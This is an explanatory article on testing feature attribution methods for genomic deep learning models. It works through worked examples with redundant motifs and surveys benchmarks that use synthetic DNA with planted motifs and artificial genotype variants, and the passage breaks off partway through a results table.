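# Testing feature attribution against experiments in genomics, and whether such tests can be built for other neural networks

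## DNA sequence models, attribution maps and what it means for a map to be correct

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a neural network by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The parts can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or, in genomics, the letters of a stretch of DNA. Together, the scores form an attribution map. The many methods for computing these maps often disagree, and for most networks nobody knows independently what the right map would be. Genomics is a partial exception, because biologists can alter the same DNA in a test tube or a living cell and measure what changes.

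### Promoters, enhancers and motifs

DNA is a chain of four kinds of base, written A, C, G and T. Only a small part of the human genome codes for proteins. Some of the rest controls when, where and how strongly each gene is active. A promoter sits where the cell starts copying a gene into RNA. An enhancer raises a gene's activity from further away, sometimes tens of thousands of bases. Both work through transcription factors, which are proteins that bind particular short DNA sequences and change gene activity.

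The short pattern that a factor recognises is its motif. The factor GATA1, for instance, binds words such as GATAA and GATTA. Since most motifs tolerate some variation, biologists describe them with a position weight matrix, a table that gives the probability of each base at each position of the motif. To score a candidate site $s$ of length $L$, one compares those probabilities $p_i$ with the background frequencies $q$ of the four bases and adds up the logarithms:

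$$S(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log_2 \frac{p_i(s_i)}{q(s_i)}$$

If 90 per cent of known sites have a G at some position, compared with 20 per cent of the background, a candidate with a G there gains about 2.2 points. The sum treats the positions as independent, and the matrix has a fixed length. *Transformer models in genomics* (Farooq, Atito and colleagues, 2026) points out both limits.

The bigger problem is that binding depends on context. A sequence of six or seven letters occurs by chance all over a genome, and a factor may bind one copy but not another, or bind the same copy in one tissue but not in the next. Phuycharoen, Zarrineh and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning*, studied such a case in mouse embryos, where factors of the MEIS family bind some sites more strongly in tissues that also contain a partner, HOXA2. A weight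 matrix for MEIS alone cannot capture this effect, but a neural network that takes the surrounding sequence as input might.

### What a sequence model takes in and predicts

A sequence model takes a stretch of DNA and predicts what a laboratory assay would measure there. The input is usually one-hot encoded, so each base becomes a column of four numbers, with a 1 in the row for that base and 0 in the other three. A sequence of 200 bases becomes a 4 × 200 grid $x$, which the model $f$ turns into a prediction $f(x)$.

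The training targets come from a few standard assays. ChIP-seq uses an antibody to pull a chosen protein out of the cell along with the DNA bound to it, and sequencing that DNA shows roughly where the protein binds. ATAC-seq uses an enzyme that can reach only loosely packed DNA, so it maps accessibility, meaning which stretches other proteins can reach. RNA-seq measures gene expression by counting RNA copies. Each assay yields a track, which is a value for every position or small bin along the genome. Training adjusts the model until its predicted tracks resemble the measured ones.

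The first networks of this type to attract wide attention, DeepBind and DeepSEA in 2015, detected local motifs in fairly short inputs. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, January 2026) describes the current example, a Google DeepMind model. AlphaGenome takes in about one million bases of human or mouse DNA. For a human sequence, it outputs 5,930 tracks of 11 types, which cover expression, the start points of transcription, splicing (how the cell cuts and joins RNA), accessibility, chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA, transcription factor binding, and contact maps showing which parts of the DNA touch each other in the folded genome. Some outputs have a value for every base, while binding has one value per 128 bases and the contact maps have one per 2,048.

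To predict a mutation's effect, one runs such a model on the sequence with and without the mutation and subtracts one output from the other. AlphaGenome matched or beat the best outside model on 25 of 26 tests of this kind. The tests included reporter-assay measurements, with which its predictions correlate at up to 0.65, and experiments that silenced enhancers in cells, where it still underestimates the effects of very distant enhancers. Avsec and colleagues also name cell-type-specific patterns as a weakness. These limits matter for attribution because, when a prediction is wrong, a map can at best show correctly how the model reached it.

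AlphaGenome learns from measured tracks, whereas a genomic language model learns from DNA alone, by predicting missing or next bases as text models do with words.

### Five ways to compute a map

The simplest method copies what a geneticist would do. In silico mutagenesis (ISM) changes each base of the input in turn and records the change in the model's prediction:

$$\text{ISM}_{i,b} = f(x^{i \to b}) - f(x)$$

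Here $x^{i \to b}$ is the sequence with base $b$ at position $i$. Phuycharoen and colleagues add up the effects of the three alternative bases at each position to get one score per base. ISM needs three predictions per base, so a complete map of AlphaGenome's input would take about three million runs. In practice, people apply it to a short stretch of interest.

Gradient-times-input takes much less computation. It multiplies each input number by the slope of the prediction with respect to that number, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. In one-hot DNA, only the base present at each position has a nonzero input, so each position gets one score. However, the slope only describes how the prediction changes very close to the actual input, and the prediction can be flat there but change a lot farther away.

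Integrated gradients address this by adding up slopes along a straight line. The line starts at a reference $x'$, the neutral input against which the method measures contributions, and ends at the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and showed that the scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

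DeepLIFT has the same property and also needs a reference, but it works back through the network layer by layer in a single pass. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) starts from the difference between each neuron's activation on the actual input and on the reference. In a layer that computes a weighted sum, input $i$ contributes $w_i \Delta x_i$. For a nonlinear neuron with input $z$ and output $y$, the paper's Rescale rule uses the ratio $\Delta y / \Delta z$ where a gradient method would use the derivative. Multiplying these factors from the output back to the input gives the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with different wiring can compute the same function but get different DeepLIFT scores. Whether that is a defect depends on whether one wants to explain the function or the internal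 steps by which a particular network computes it.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Start with every input absent, add the $M$ inputs one at a time in some order $R$, note how much the payoff $v$ rises when input $i$ joins the set $S_R$ of those already there, and average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \big[ v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R) \big]$$

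Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, among methods whose scores add up to the prediction, only Shapley values satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition, consistency, requires that an input's score not fall when the model changes so that the input's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are. The proof leaves open what counts as an "absent" input, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that different choices lead to different scores for the same prediction.

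Methods that need a reference input have the same difficulty. The usual reference for a photograph is a black image, but DNA has no equivalent. A grid of zeros does not correspond to any sequence, and Phuycharoen and colleagues note that the prediction for it is not well defined in a network that has only received one-hot input. Points halfway between two sequences are not sequences either. Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results using either the average base frequencies of the background or a set of shuffled copies of the original sequence as the reference.

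### Two redundant motifs

A small example shows how far the methods can differ with no error in any of them. Suppose a stretch of DNA contains two copies of a motif, either copy is enough for full binding, and the model has learned exactly that. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the two copies, 0 for absent and 1 for present, and let

$$f(a, b) = \min(1,\ a + b), \qquad a = b = 1, \qquad \text{reference } a = b = 0.$$

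Shrikumar and colleagues use the same function to explain why they built DeepLIFT. The calculations are short:

- ISM, treating the loss of a motif as one mutation: $f(0,1) = f(1,1) = 1$, so removing either copy changes nothing. Each scores 0.
- Gradient-times-input: $f$ is flat wherever $a + b > 1$, so the slope is 0 and each copy scores 0.
- Integrated gradients: on the line $a = b = \alpha$ the slope with respect to $a$ is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 from there on. The integral is 0.5, and each copy scores 0.5.
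- DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule: the sum $a + b$ rises by 2 from the reference while the output rises by 1. The ratio is 0.5, and each copy scores 0.5.
- Shapley values: whichever copy comes first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Over the two orders, each averages 0.5.

ISM measures the effect of losing one copy, which here is zero. The two copies together account for the whole prediction, and the last three methods divide that total between them. This also happens in real networks. Phuycharoen and colleagues found that max-pooling, a common network component that passes on only the strongest match in a region, interferes with mutation-based scores when a motif occurs more than once. Adding a second component that averages over the region seemed to reduce the problem.

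The methods group differently for $f = \min(a, b)$, where both motifs must be present and the weaker one sets the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the case $a = 1$, $b = 3$. The table gives each method's scores for $a$ and then $b$, with ISM as the drop in $f$ when a motif is set to 0.

| Method | Either motif is enough: min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1 | Both are needed: min(a, b) at a = 1, b = 3 |
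|---|---|---|
| ISM | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Shrikumar and colleagues thought the split of 1 and 0 was misleading, so they added a second DeepLIFT rule that gives each motif half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, whose method gives 1 and 0, thought that preferring either answer was somewhat subjective.

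This result depends on the choice of reference. Suppose the reference for the redundant pair is a shuffled sequence that happens to keep one copy of the motif intact. The prediction for the reference is then already 1, so the scores must sum to $1 - 1 = 0$, and integrated gradients give both motifs 0, just as ISM does.

Experiments differ in the same way as the methods. If the cell itself works like $\min(1, a + b)$, an experiment that mutates one base at a time will find no effect at either motif, so ISM will look right and the Shapley values wrong. If the maps are instead compared with a catalogue of binding sites, which will list both motifs, the result will be reversed. So a low score on one kind of test may only mean that the map and the experiment measure different quantities.

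This probably explains some of the disagreement found in practice. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, ran five attribution methods on three genomic models fine-tuned to predict the binding of five transcription factors. The average rank correlation was below 0.4 for every pair of methods. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed best on the 20 highest-scoring positions, as the table suggests they would. They shared about 13 of the 20, an overlap of 0.494 when shared positions are divided by all positions either method picked. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which of the methods, if any, captures the model's reasoning. This is a fair warning against relying on a single method, as 86 per cent of the 3,575 genomics papers they surveyed did, but disagreement alone does not show that any of the maps is wrong.

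### Map, model and cell

One of AlphaGenome's maps shows how a map can be checked against biology. In some patients with a T-cell leukaemia, a tiny insertion in non-coding DNA raises the activity of *TAL1*, a cancer gene 7,500 bases away. Avsec and colleagues ran ISM on the predicted expression of *TAL1* with and without the insertion. In the normal sequence, no mutation within 40 bases of the site had a predicted effect. With the insertion, a motif for the factor MYB stood out, which laboratory work had already identified as the cause. A second motif nearby also stood out. It resembles the binding site of the ETS family of factors, but nobody knows whether it does anything.

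An attribution map, the model it explains and the cell can be compared in pairs, and each comparison tests something different. Faithfulness is the agreement between the map and what the model computes. Biological validity is the agreement between the map and what the DNA does in the cell. Predictive accuracy is the agreement between the model's predictions and what is measured in the cell. The MYB motif passes the test of biological validity, but the measurement needed to test the ETS-like motif is missing.

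When a map and an experiment disagree, the attribution method may be at fault, for instance because of a badly chosen reference, or the method may be fine and the model wrong. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, fine-tuned models to recognise 512-base windows that contain a binding site. For the factors SP1 and TBP, the integrated-gradients maps almost never highlighted the annotated site. But the models also scored uniformly random DNA higher than real sites (0.983 against 0.745 for TBP, and 0.946 against 0.917 for SP1). This suggests that they barely relied on the motif, in which case a faithful map would not show that they did. The random-DNA test is not decisive alone, since the model for a third factor, MAX, scored random DNA almost as high as real sites and its maps did highlight the motif. However, a second result supports the same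 conclusion about SP1 and TBP. For those two factors, a simple classifier that uses only short DNA words came within 0.1 of the full model's area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect), while for the factor CTCF it fell 0.32 short. All of the full models were accurate on held-out data, so high accuracy did not show whether a model used the motif.

A model can also be accurate on natural DNA but less accurate on mutations. *Fundamentals for predicting transcriptional regulations from DNA sequence patterns* explains that most sequence models train on a single standard genome, partly because full genotypes are often unavailable for the samples that were measured. The training data therefore include measurements for many different stretches of DNA but hardly ever for two versions of the same stretch, which is the comparison an ISM map makes.

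The assay can also be at fault. ChIP-seq depends on how specific the antibody is, and its peaks span hundreds or thousands of bases, while a motif spans six to ten. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code* that neither ChIP-seq nor ATAC-seq alone establishes that a sequence has a causal function. A protein can bind DNA without changing the activity of any gene, so a map that does not highlight the binding site may be right about expression even though it disagrees with the binding data.

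ISM helps to separate these cases because its scores are the model's own predictions for mutated sequences. If an experiment makes the same mutations and measures the quantity that the model predicts, any disagreement with the ISM map must come from the model or the assay, and repeating the experiment shows roughly how much the assay contributes. If ISM agrees with the experiment and another method does not, the other method is either at fault or measuring something different.

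### Faithful to the model or true to the world

An attribution method sometimes cannot be both faithful to the model and biologically valid. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in an absent input. The first ignores the input's statistical dependence on the known inputs, while the second preserves it. In one test, they trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The first version gave body mass index no credit. This is faithful to the model, which doesn't use it. The second gave it some credit because it is correlated with inputs the model does use.

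The better version depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues simulated loan applicants who changed the features that each version ranked highest, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster when applicants followed the first version. They then took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a sparse linear model. Here the second version recovered more of the 40 genes. A sparse model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and a map that is strictly faithful to the model reproduces that arbitrary choice. The second version was therefore more useful for a biologist deciding which genes to test next, although it was less faithful to the model.

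In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) complain that research on interpretation often confuses these two purposes, which they call model audit and scientific inference. They argue that conclusions about the world need an explicit account of how the model relates to it. The two purposes are easy to confuse with DNA because a tall peak on a known motif can seem to confirm the method, the model and the biology at once. Zhou and colleagues point out that a map can match biology by coincidence while misrepresenting what the model learned.

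### Why most networks lack a third corner

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or artefacts of altering the data, so they turned to axioms. They were thinking mostly of images. One test they considered measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object in a photograph. But a network may correctly use the surroundings too, so the box does not record which pixels a correct classifier has to use. In their picture of a butterfly on a leaf, for example, some of the attribution fell on the leaf.

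DNA is different because the cell processes the same sequence as the model. *Genomics enters the deep learning era* describes a trained network as an emulation of the machinery that binds DNA, on which one can run experiments. In principle, one can also make any single-base change to real DNA that one can make to the model's input, and measure the result with the assay that supplied the training data. For a film review, by contrast, the label "positive" comes from a reader, and the only independent evidence about which words matter is what people say about them.

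That kind of evidence measures what Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. They distinguish it from faithfulness and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. If plausibility is the only outside check, we can't tell a model that gets the right answer for an odd reason from a method that misreports a sensible model, because in both cases the map doesn't match what people expect.

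It is hard to test whether a map correctly describes the model, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers who study language models therefore measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Genomics has the same problem, since a measurement in a cell can show that a map describes the DNA incorrectly but cannot by itself show that the map describes the model correctly.

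## Tests on synthetic DNA with planted motifs

Nobody can observe a network's decision process, so some researchers control what the network has to learn. They generate DNA sequences on a computer, plant motifs in them, and train a network on the labeled sequences. An attribution map for that network should be highest at the motifs. The test involves no cells or assays, so when the map misses a motif, the error comes from either the attribution method or the network. However, the ground truth describes only the artificial data, and the network may have learned something else from them.

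### Motifs in random DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on synthetic DNA with planted motifs in 2017, and later benchmarks copied the design. Experimenters generate a random DNA sequence, sample a binding site from a transcription factor's table of base probabilities and insert it at a random position. They train the network to distinguish sequences with the motif from those without it, then check the attributions against the recorded insertions. In one version, the positive sequences were 1,000 bases long and contained a motif for the factor TAL1, whose core is the sequence CAGATG.

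In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, Koo and Ploenzke (2021) set a harder task with 20,000 synthetic sequences of 200 bases. Each positive sequence contained three to five sites drawn from the motifs of five transcription factors, in any order and at any spacing. The sites in negative sequences came from a pool that also held 100 other motifs, so a negative sequence could include one of the five by chance. No single site decides the label, so the network has to recognise a combination.

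One can score a map by treating it as a classifier that sorts positions into motif and background. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random motif position outscores a random background position, and its chance level is 0.5. Many benchmarks prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (auPRC). When positions are ranked from highest to lowest score, precision at a given rank is the share of positions down to that rank that lie in a motif, and recall is the share of all motif positions found by that rank. The chance level of the auPRC is roughly the share of the sequence that motifs cover, which is about 0.1 if they cover 40 of 400 bases and about 0.25 if they cover 100, so an auPRC is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

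Random DNA also contains motifs that nobody planted. With equal base frequencies, a given six-letter word appears about 0.24 times per 1,000 bases, so roughly one in five random sequences of that length would contain CAGATG by chance. If the network responds to it, a faithful map will highlight it, and this will count as an error because the motif isn't in the answer key. Koo and Ploenzke acknowledge this limitation of their benchmark.

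### A more realistic simulation

Real regulatory DNA is less tidy. Factors bind in groups, and the motifs of activating factors tend to sit near the centre of a regulatory element. A method that does well on randomly scattered motifs may therefore do badly on a genome. To narrow this gap, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, built artificial sequences from real ones. They began with 400-base stretches of human DNA. The positive stretches were accessible in a chosen cell type, and the negative ones only in other cell types. The pipeline has five steps:

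1. A motif-discovery program looks for motifs that are more common in the positive set than in the negative set.
2. A second program finds every instance of those motifs in both sets and records its position. Motifs that are not clearly enriched drop out.
3. The pipeline shuffles each positive sequence in a way that preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. It then puts the recorded motif instances back in their original places, letter for letter.
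4. Each negative sequence gets a shuffled copy of a randomly chosen positive sequence as its background, and its own motif instances go back in at their original places. This matches the share of G and C in the two backgrounds, so a network cannot separate the sets by that share alone.
5. The second program scans everything again, to add any motifs that the shuffling created by accident to the record.

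The shuffling scrambles any motif that the discovery program missed, so the recorded motifs are the main evidence left for the label. These motifs keep their real positions and combinations, and the negative sequences contain motifs too. This makes the data more realistic, but part of the ground truth is missing. The labels still come from the cell, so Prakash and colleagues know where each candidate motif sits but not the rule by which the motifs determine whether a stretch is accessible.

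Prakash and colleagues made one dataset for each of five human cell lines. On each dataset, they fine-tuned two existing networks, DeepSEA Beluga and Basset, and trained a support vector machine (SVM) that classifies sequences by the short, gapped subsequences they contain. On held-out sequences, DeepSEA reached AUROCs of 0.795 to 0.845 and Basset 0.767 to 0.806. The benchmark covered 19 variants of six types of attribution method. For each cell line, they took the 10,000 training sequences that DeepSEA most strongly predicted to be positive and ranked the positions in each sequence by the absolute value of their attribution scores. They then computed an auPRC for each sequence and averaged the results.

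DeepLIFT tended to rank first and ISM second. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient-times-input, the simpler method they were meant to improve on. For DeepLIFT, the choice of reference mattered more than the choice between its two rules. Using shuffled copies of the sequence as the reference worked consistently better than using a fixed neutral input such as all zeros, and the gain levelled off at about 20 copies.

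#### Why GradCAM did well on simple data and badly here

The most instructive result concerns GradCAM, a method from computer vision. A convolutional layer slides many small pattern detectors, called filters, along the sequence. Filter $k$ produces an activation $A_i^k$ at each position $i$. GradCAM gives each filter one weight, the average gradient of the output $y$ over all $L$ positions, and adds up the weighted activations:

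$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_i^k}, \qquad \text{score}_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_i^k\Big)$$

In 2021, An Zheng and colleagues published a variant that uses the first layer and multiplies the result by the input gradients. It did well on the TAL1 test described above but poorly on the realistic data, especially with the DeepSEA network.

GradCAM did badly on the realistic data because it averages each filter's gradients over all positions. Suppose a layer has four positions and a filter has an activation of 1 at all of them, but the output depends only on the second. The gradients are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the filter's weight is 0.25 and GradCAM gives every position a score of 0.25. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives the correct scores of 0, 1, 0 and 0. Averaging does no harm if a filter's match has the same effect on the output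 at every position. That was probably so in the TAL1 test, since DeepSEA's first-layer filters are eight bases long and can recognise the whole of CAGATG. In the realistic data, the same match can matter at the centre and not at the edge, or only next to another motif. GradCAM did less badly with Basset, whose filters are 19 bases long and can hold more complete motifs.

Prakash and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the layer and removing the averaging. With DeepSEA, multiplying each activation by its own gradient beat GradCAM by very large margins. With Basset, it did better in four of the five cell types, by large margins in three, and slightly worse in K562. The fault was therefore in the method, and it did not show up in the simple benchmark because that task never required context.

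#### Integrated gradients and ISM

Prakash and colleagues looked for the reason integrated gradients performed poorly. They first ruled out using too few points along the line from the reference to the input sequence, since 10 and 20 points gave nearly identical results. They suspect the line itself, because it passes through sequences with fractional bases, which were absent from the network's training data. Such sequences cannot exist, so the scores partly describe the network's behaviour on impossible inputs. Along the line, the network's output did not change smoothly from its value at the reference to its value at the input sequence, and sometimes moved further from that final value.

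The paper offers two explanations for ISM's second place. Changing a single base may not be enough to disrupt a motif, in which case ISM misses something that the network uses. Or some of the recorded motifs may have no effect because the context they need is absent, in which case ISM's low scores for them are correct, even though the benchmark counts them as errors. The auPRC does not show which explanation is correct. ISM measures exactly how the network's output changes when one base changes, so its lower auPRC is weak evidence that it describes the network worse than DeepLIFT does.

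### Equally accurate networks, unequal maps

DeepSEA, the more accurate network, gave the best maps in that benchmark, but Koo and Ploenzke found on synthetic data that accuracy does not guarantee a clear map. They varied the activation function, which converts a filter's weighted sum into its output. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When they used an exponential in the first layer instead, accuracy hardly changed, but the maps recovered the planted motifs better with every attribution method they tried. A deep network with another common activation, the sigmoid, classified sequences well compared with a shallow network but gave much poorer maps.

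They argue that an exponential amplifies everything in its input, including noise, so the network can succeed only if its filters suppress the background first. This pushes each filter towards learning a whole motif. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, had found that networks able to assemble motifs in deeper layers tend to learn only fragments of them in the first layer.

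Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*. They trained 390 networks on a similar task, varying the activation functions and training techniques, and kept the 327 with an AUROC above 0.97. For each network, they divided the average attribution score at the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. A ratio below 1 means the ten highest scores outside the motifs are larger, on average, than the scores within them. The table shows averages for five of their 26 configurations, with the plain gradient as the attribution method. Batch normalisation, which appears in some rows, rescales a layer's values during training.

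| Training | First-layer activation | AUROC | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to inputs, batch normalisation | Exponential | 0.981 | 2.98 |
| Noise added to inputs, no batch normalisation | ReLU | 0.982 | 0.94 |
| Standard, batch normalisation | Exponential | 0.974 | 2.45 |
| Standard, batch normalisation | ReLU | 0.981 | 1.48 |
| Adversarial, no batch normalisation | ReLU | 0.973 | 0.47 |

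Across all 26 configurations, AUROC ranged only from 0.973 to 0.983, while the ratio ranged from 0.47 to 2.98. All 13 exponential configurations had a ratio above 1, while 8 of the 13 ReLU configurations had a ratio below 1. Someone who chose a network by AUROC could easily get one whose attribution maps mostly highlight background.

Part of the trouble comes from the networks rather than the gradient method. Koo and Ploenzke found ISM the most reliable method on their data, but even ISM recovered motifs poorly from some accurate networks. A high ISM score in the background means the network does respond to a mutation there. Such a network can still classify whole sequences correctly, as long as the motifs outweigh the noise, but it would predict the effects of single mutations poorly.

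With real DNA nobody has the planted positions, so Majdandzic and colleagues looked for a substitute. They reasoned that true motifs should recur across many maps, while noise should differ from one sequence to the next. One of their measures collects the six-letter words $w$ in the top-scoring tenth of positions and compares their frequencies $P(w)$ with the frequencies $Q(w)$ of the same words in all the sequences:

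$$D = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

A high $D$ means that the same few words repeatedly receive high attribution. $D$ correlated only loosely with the signal-to-noise ratio. A second measure, based on attribution scores averaged over three neighbouring positions, worked better and was higher for every configuration with exponential activations than for any with ReLU. On real accessibility data, the most accurate of 26 networks did not have the most consistent maps. Consistent maps can also be wrong, and Majdandzic and colleagues point out that a network that had learned a few motifs well would score higher than one that had learned many.

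### A part of the gradient that the data leave free

In a later paper, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, traced some of the noise to the way the input encodes DNA. In a one-hot column, the four numbers for A, C, G and T always add up to 1. Now take a trained network $f$ and add a term that depends on one position:

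$$g(x) = f(x) + c\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

The bracket is zero for every real sequence, so $f$ and $g$ make identical predictions on all DNA, whatever the constant $c$. But all four gradients at that position differ by $c$ between $f$ and $g$, and so does the gradient-times-input score. No amount of DNA data can determine $c$, which depends on chance details of training. Majdandzic and colleagues found that larger random starting weights made the problem worse.

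In geometric terms, the possible inputs at each position lie on a plane, called a simplex, inside a four-dimensional space. The part of the gradient at right angles to the plane describes what would happen if the input left it, which DNA never does. To remove that part, one subtracts the average of the four gradients. If $G_{l,a}$ is the gradient for base $a$ at position $l$, then

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b} G_{l,b}$$

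Suppose the gradients at a position are 0.9 for A and 0.5 for each of C, G and T, and the sequence has a C there. Gradient-times-input gives the C a score of 0.5, which makes it look important. But based on the gradients, changing the C to G or T would have no estimated effect, and changing it to A would raise the output by an estimated 0.4. Subtracting the average gradient of 0.6 gives the C a corrected score of −0.1.

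The correction also brings the gradient closer to ISM. If $s$ is the base actually present, a little algebra gives

$$G_{l,s} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_b G_{l,b} = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{b \neq s}\big(G_{l,b} - G_{l,s}\big)$$

Each bracket on the right is a straight-line estimate of the effect of mutating $s$ to $b$. The corrected score is therefore minus three quarters of the average estimated mutation effect. ISM needs no correction because it runs the network only on real sequences.

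Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on the benchmark of Koo and Ploenzke, using four networks with 50 random starts each. They applied it to plain gradients, integrated gradients and two methods that average gradients over several inputs. The corrected maps matched the planted motifs consistently and substantially better on several measures of similarity. The problem was common. In a typical map, the angle between the gradient and the plane exceeded 60 degrees at 5 to 15 per cent of positions and 30 degrees at 20 to 40 per cent. Networks trained on real ChIP-seq data gave similar figures. The correction changed some maps little, because many of the affected positions had low scores.

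For the ChIP-seq networks, the researchers used the average map of 50 networks in place of the missing ground truth. This comparison can show that the correction removes noise that varies from network to network, but it would miss any mistake common to all 50.

The choice of reference determines whether the same free constant affects the score. In the full formula for integrated gradients, the differences $x_i - x'_i$ at a position add up to zero if the reference is itself a DNA sequence, so $c$ cancels. With an all-zeros reference, they add up to 1 and $c$ stays in the score. This may partly explain why shuffled references do better than zeros.

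### Motifs found, logic missed

All of these tests check whether a map finds the right positions. *Beyond Motif Localization* (2026) also tests whether the map reflects the rule that connects them. It evaluated five attribution methods on DNA generated from known grammars, which specify how motifs are ordered, spaced and combined. Its Grammar Satisfiability Score checks whether the positive and negative scores in a map satisfy the Boolean formula behind the label, such as "motif A and motif B". Maps that located the motifs well often failed this check when the grammar required several motifs together or made one motif depend on its context.

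Some of this failure is unavoidable, because a single map holds too little information. Take two motifs that are both present, with strengths $a = b = 1$ and a reference of 0, and compare three rules. The last column is a pairwise interaction, which measures how far the effect of the two motifs together departs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

| Rule | Shapley values | ISM scores | Interaction $I$ |
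|---|---|---|---|
| Either motif is enough: min(1, a + b) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | −1 |
| Both are needed: min(a, b) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Each adds half: (a + b)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

The Shapley values are correct by their own definition, but they are the same in all three cases, so nobody could work out the rule from them. ISM distinguishes the rules here, but only if one already knows that the full prediction is 1. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) says more generally that additive scores cannot capture dependencies between motifs, and lists pairwise ISM among the remedies. Pairwise ISM requires many more predictions, since a 200-base sequence has 600 single mutations but 179,100 double ones.

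Other attempts start from whole motifs. *BaGGLS* (2025) adds up attribution scores within each recognised motif and fits a statistical model to the totals to find combinations that matter. Its test data contained the motif of the factor REST, whose two parts have a fixed order and spacing. *Uncovering BioLOGICAL Motifs and Syntax via Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* looks for motifs that are sufficient for a prediction and those that are necessary for it. It seems less promising to infer interactions from a network's attention weights, which show how strongly it links positions. *Uncovering motif interactions from convolutional-attention networks for genomics* found on synthetic data that attention in single sequences is noisy and produces many false motif interactions.

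The grammar study also found, more worryingly for the attribution methods, that structure in the gradient maps persisted as the trained weights were gradually replaced with random ones. A map that reflects what a network has learned should lose its structure as the learned weights disappear. If it doesn't, some of its structure comes from the input or the network's architecture, which may partly explain a good score for locating motifs.

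### Artificial variants in real genotypes

Researchers can also plant evidence in real human data. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, used the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data from about 500,000 people. Their networks take a person's genotype as input, rather than a DNA sequence. The genotype records 0, 1 or 2 copies of the rarer letter at each of more than half a million variable sites. The networks predict the person's height, adjusted for age and sex.

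To these real sites they added 400 artificial ones of four kinds, 100 of each. An additive variant has an effect proportional to the number of copies. For a dominant variant one copy works as well as two, and for a recessive one only two copies have an effect. The last hundred formed 50 interacting pairs, in which neither variant tells much about height alone but the combination does. Since height is a given in these data, Reynolds and Pan worked backwards from each person's height $y$. They generated a hidden value

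$$z = \rho\, y + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\; e$$

where $e$ is random noise and $\rho$ is the desired correlation, and turned it into a genotype by applying thresholds that give realistic frequencies. They then adjusted the construction for each kind of variant. The correlations were small, between 0.018 and 0.070, as is typical of a trait that many genes influence.

They averaged the absolute scores over about 33,000 held-out people and calculated the fraction of artificial variants that reached the top 1 per cent. A random ranking would give a fraction of about 0.01. SmoothGrad, in the third row, averages a map over several noisy copies of the input, and the linear test in the fourth row examines one variant at a time.

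| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
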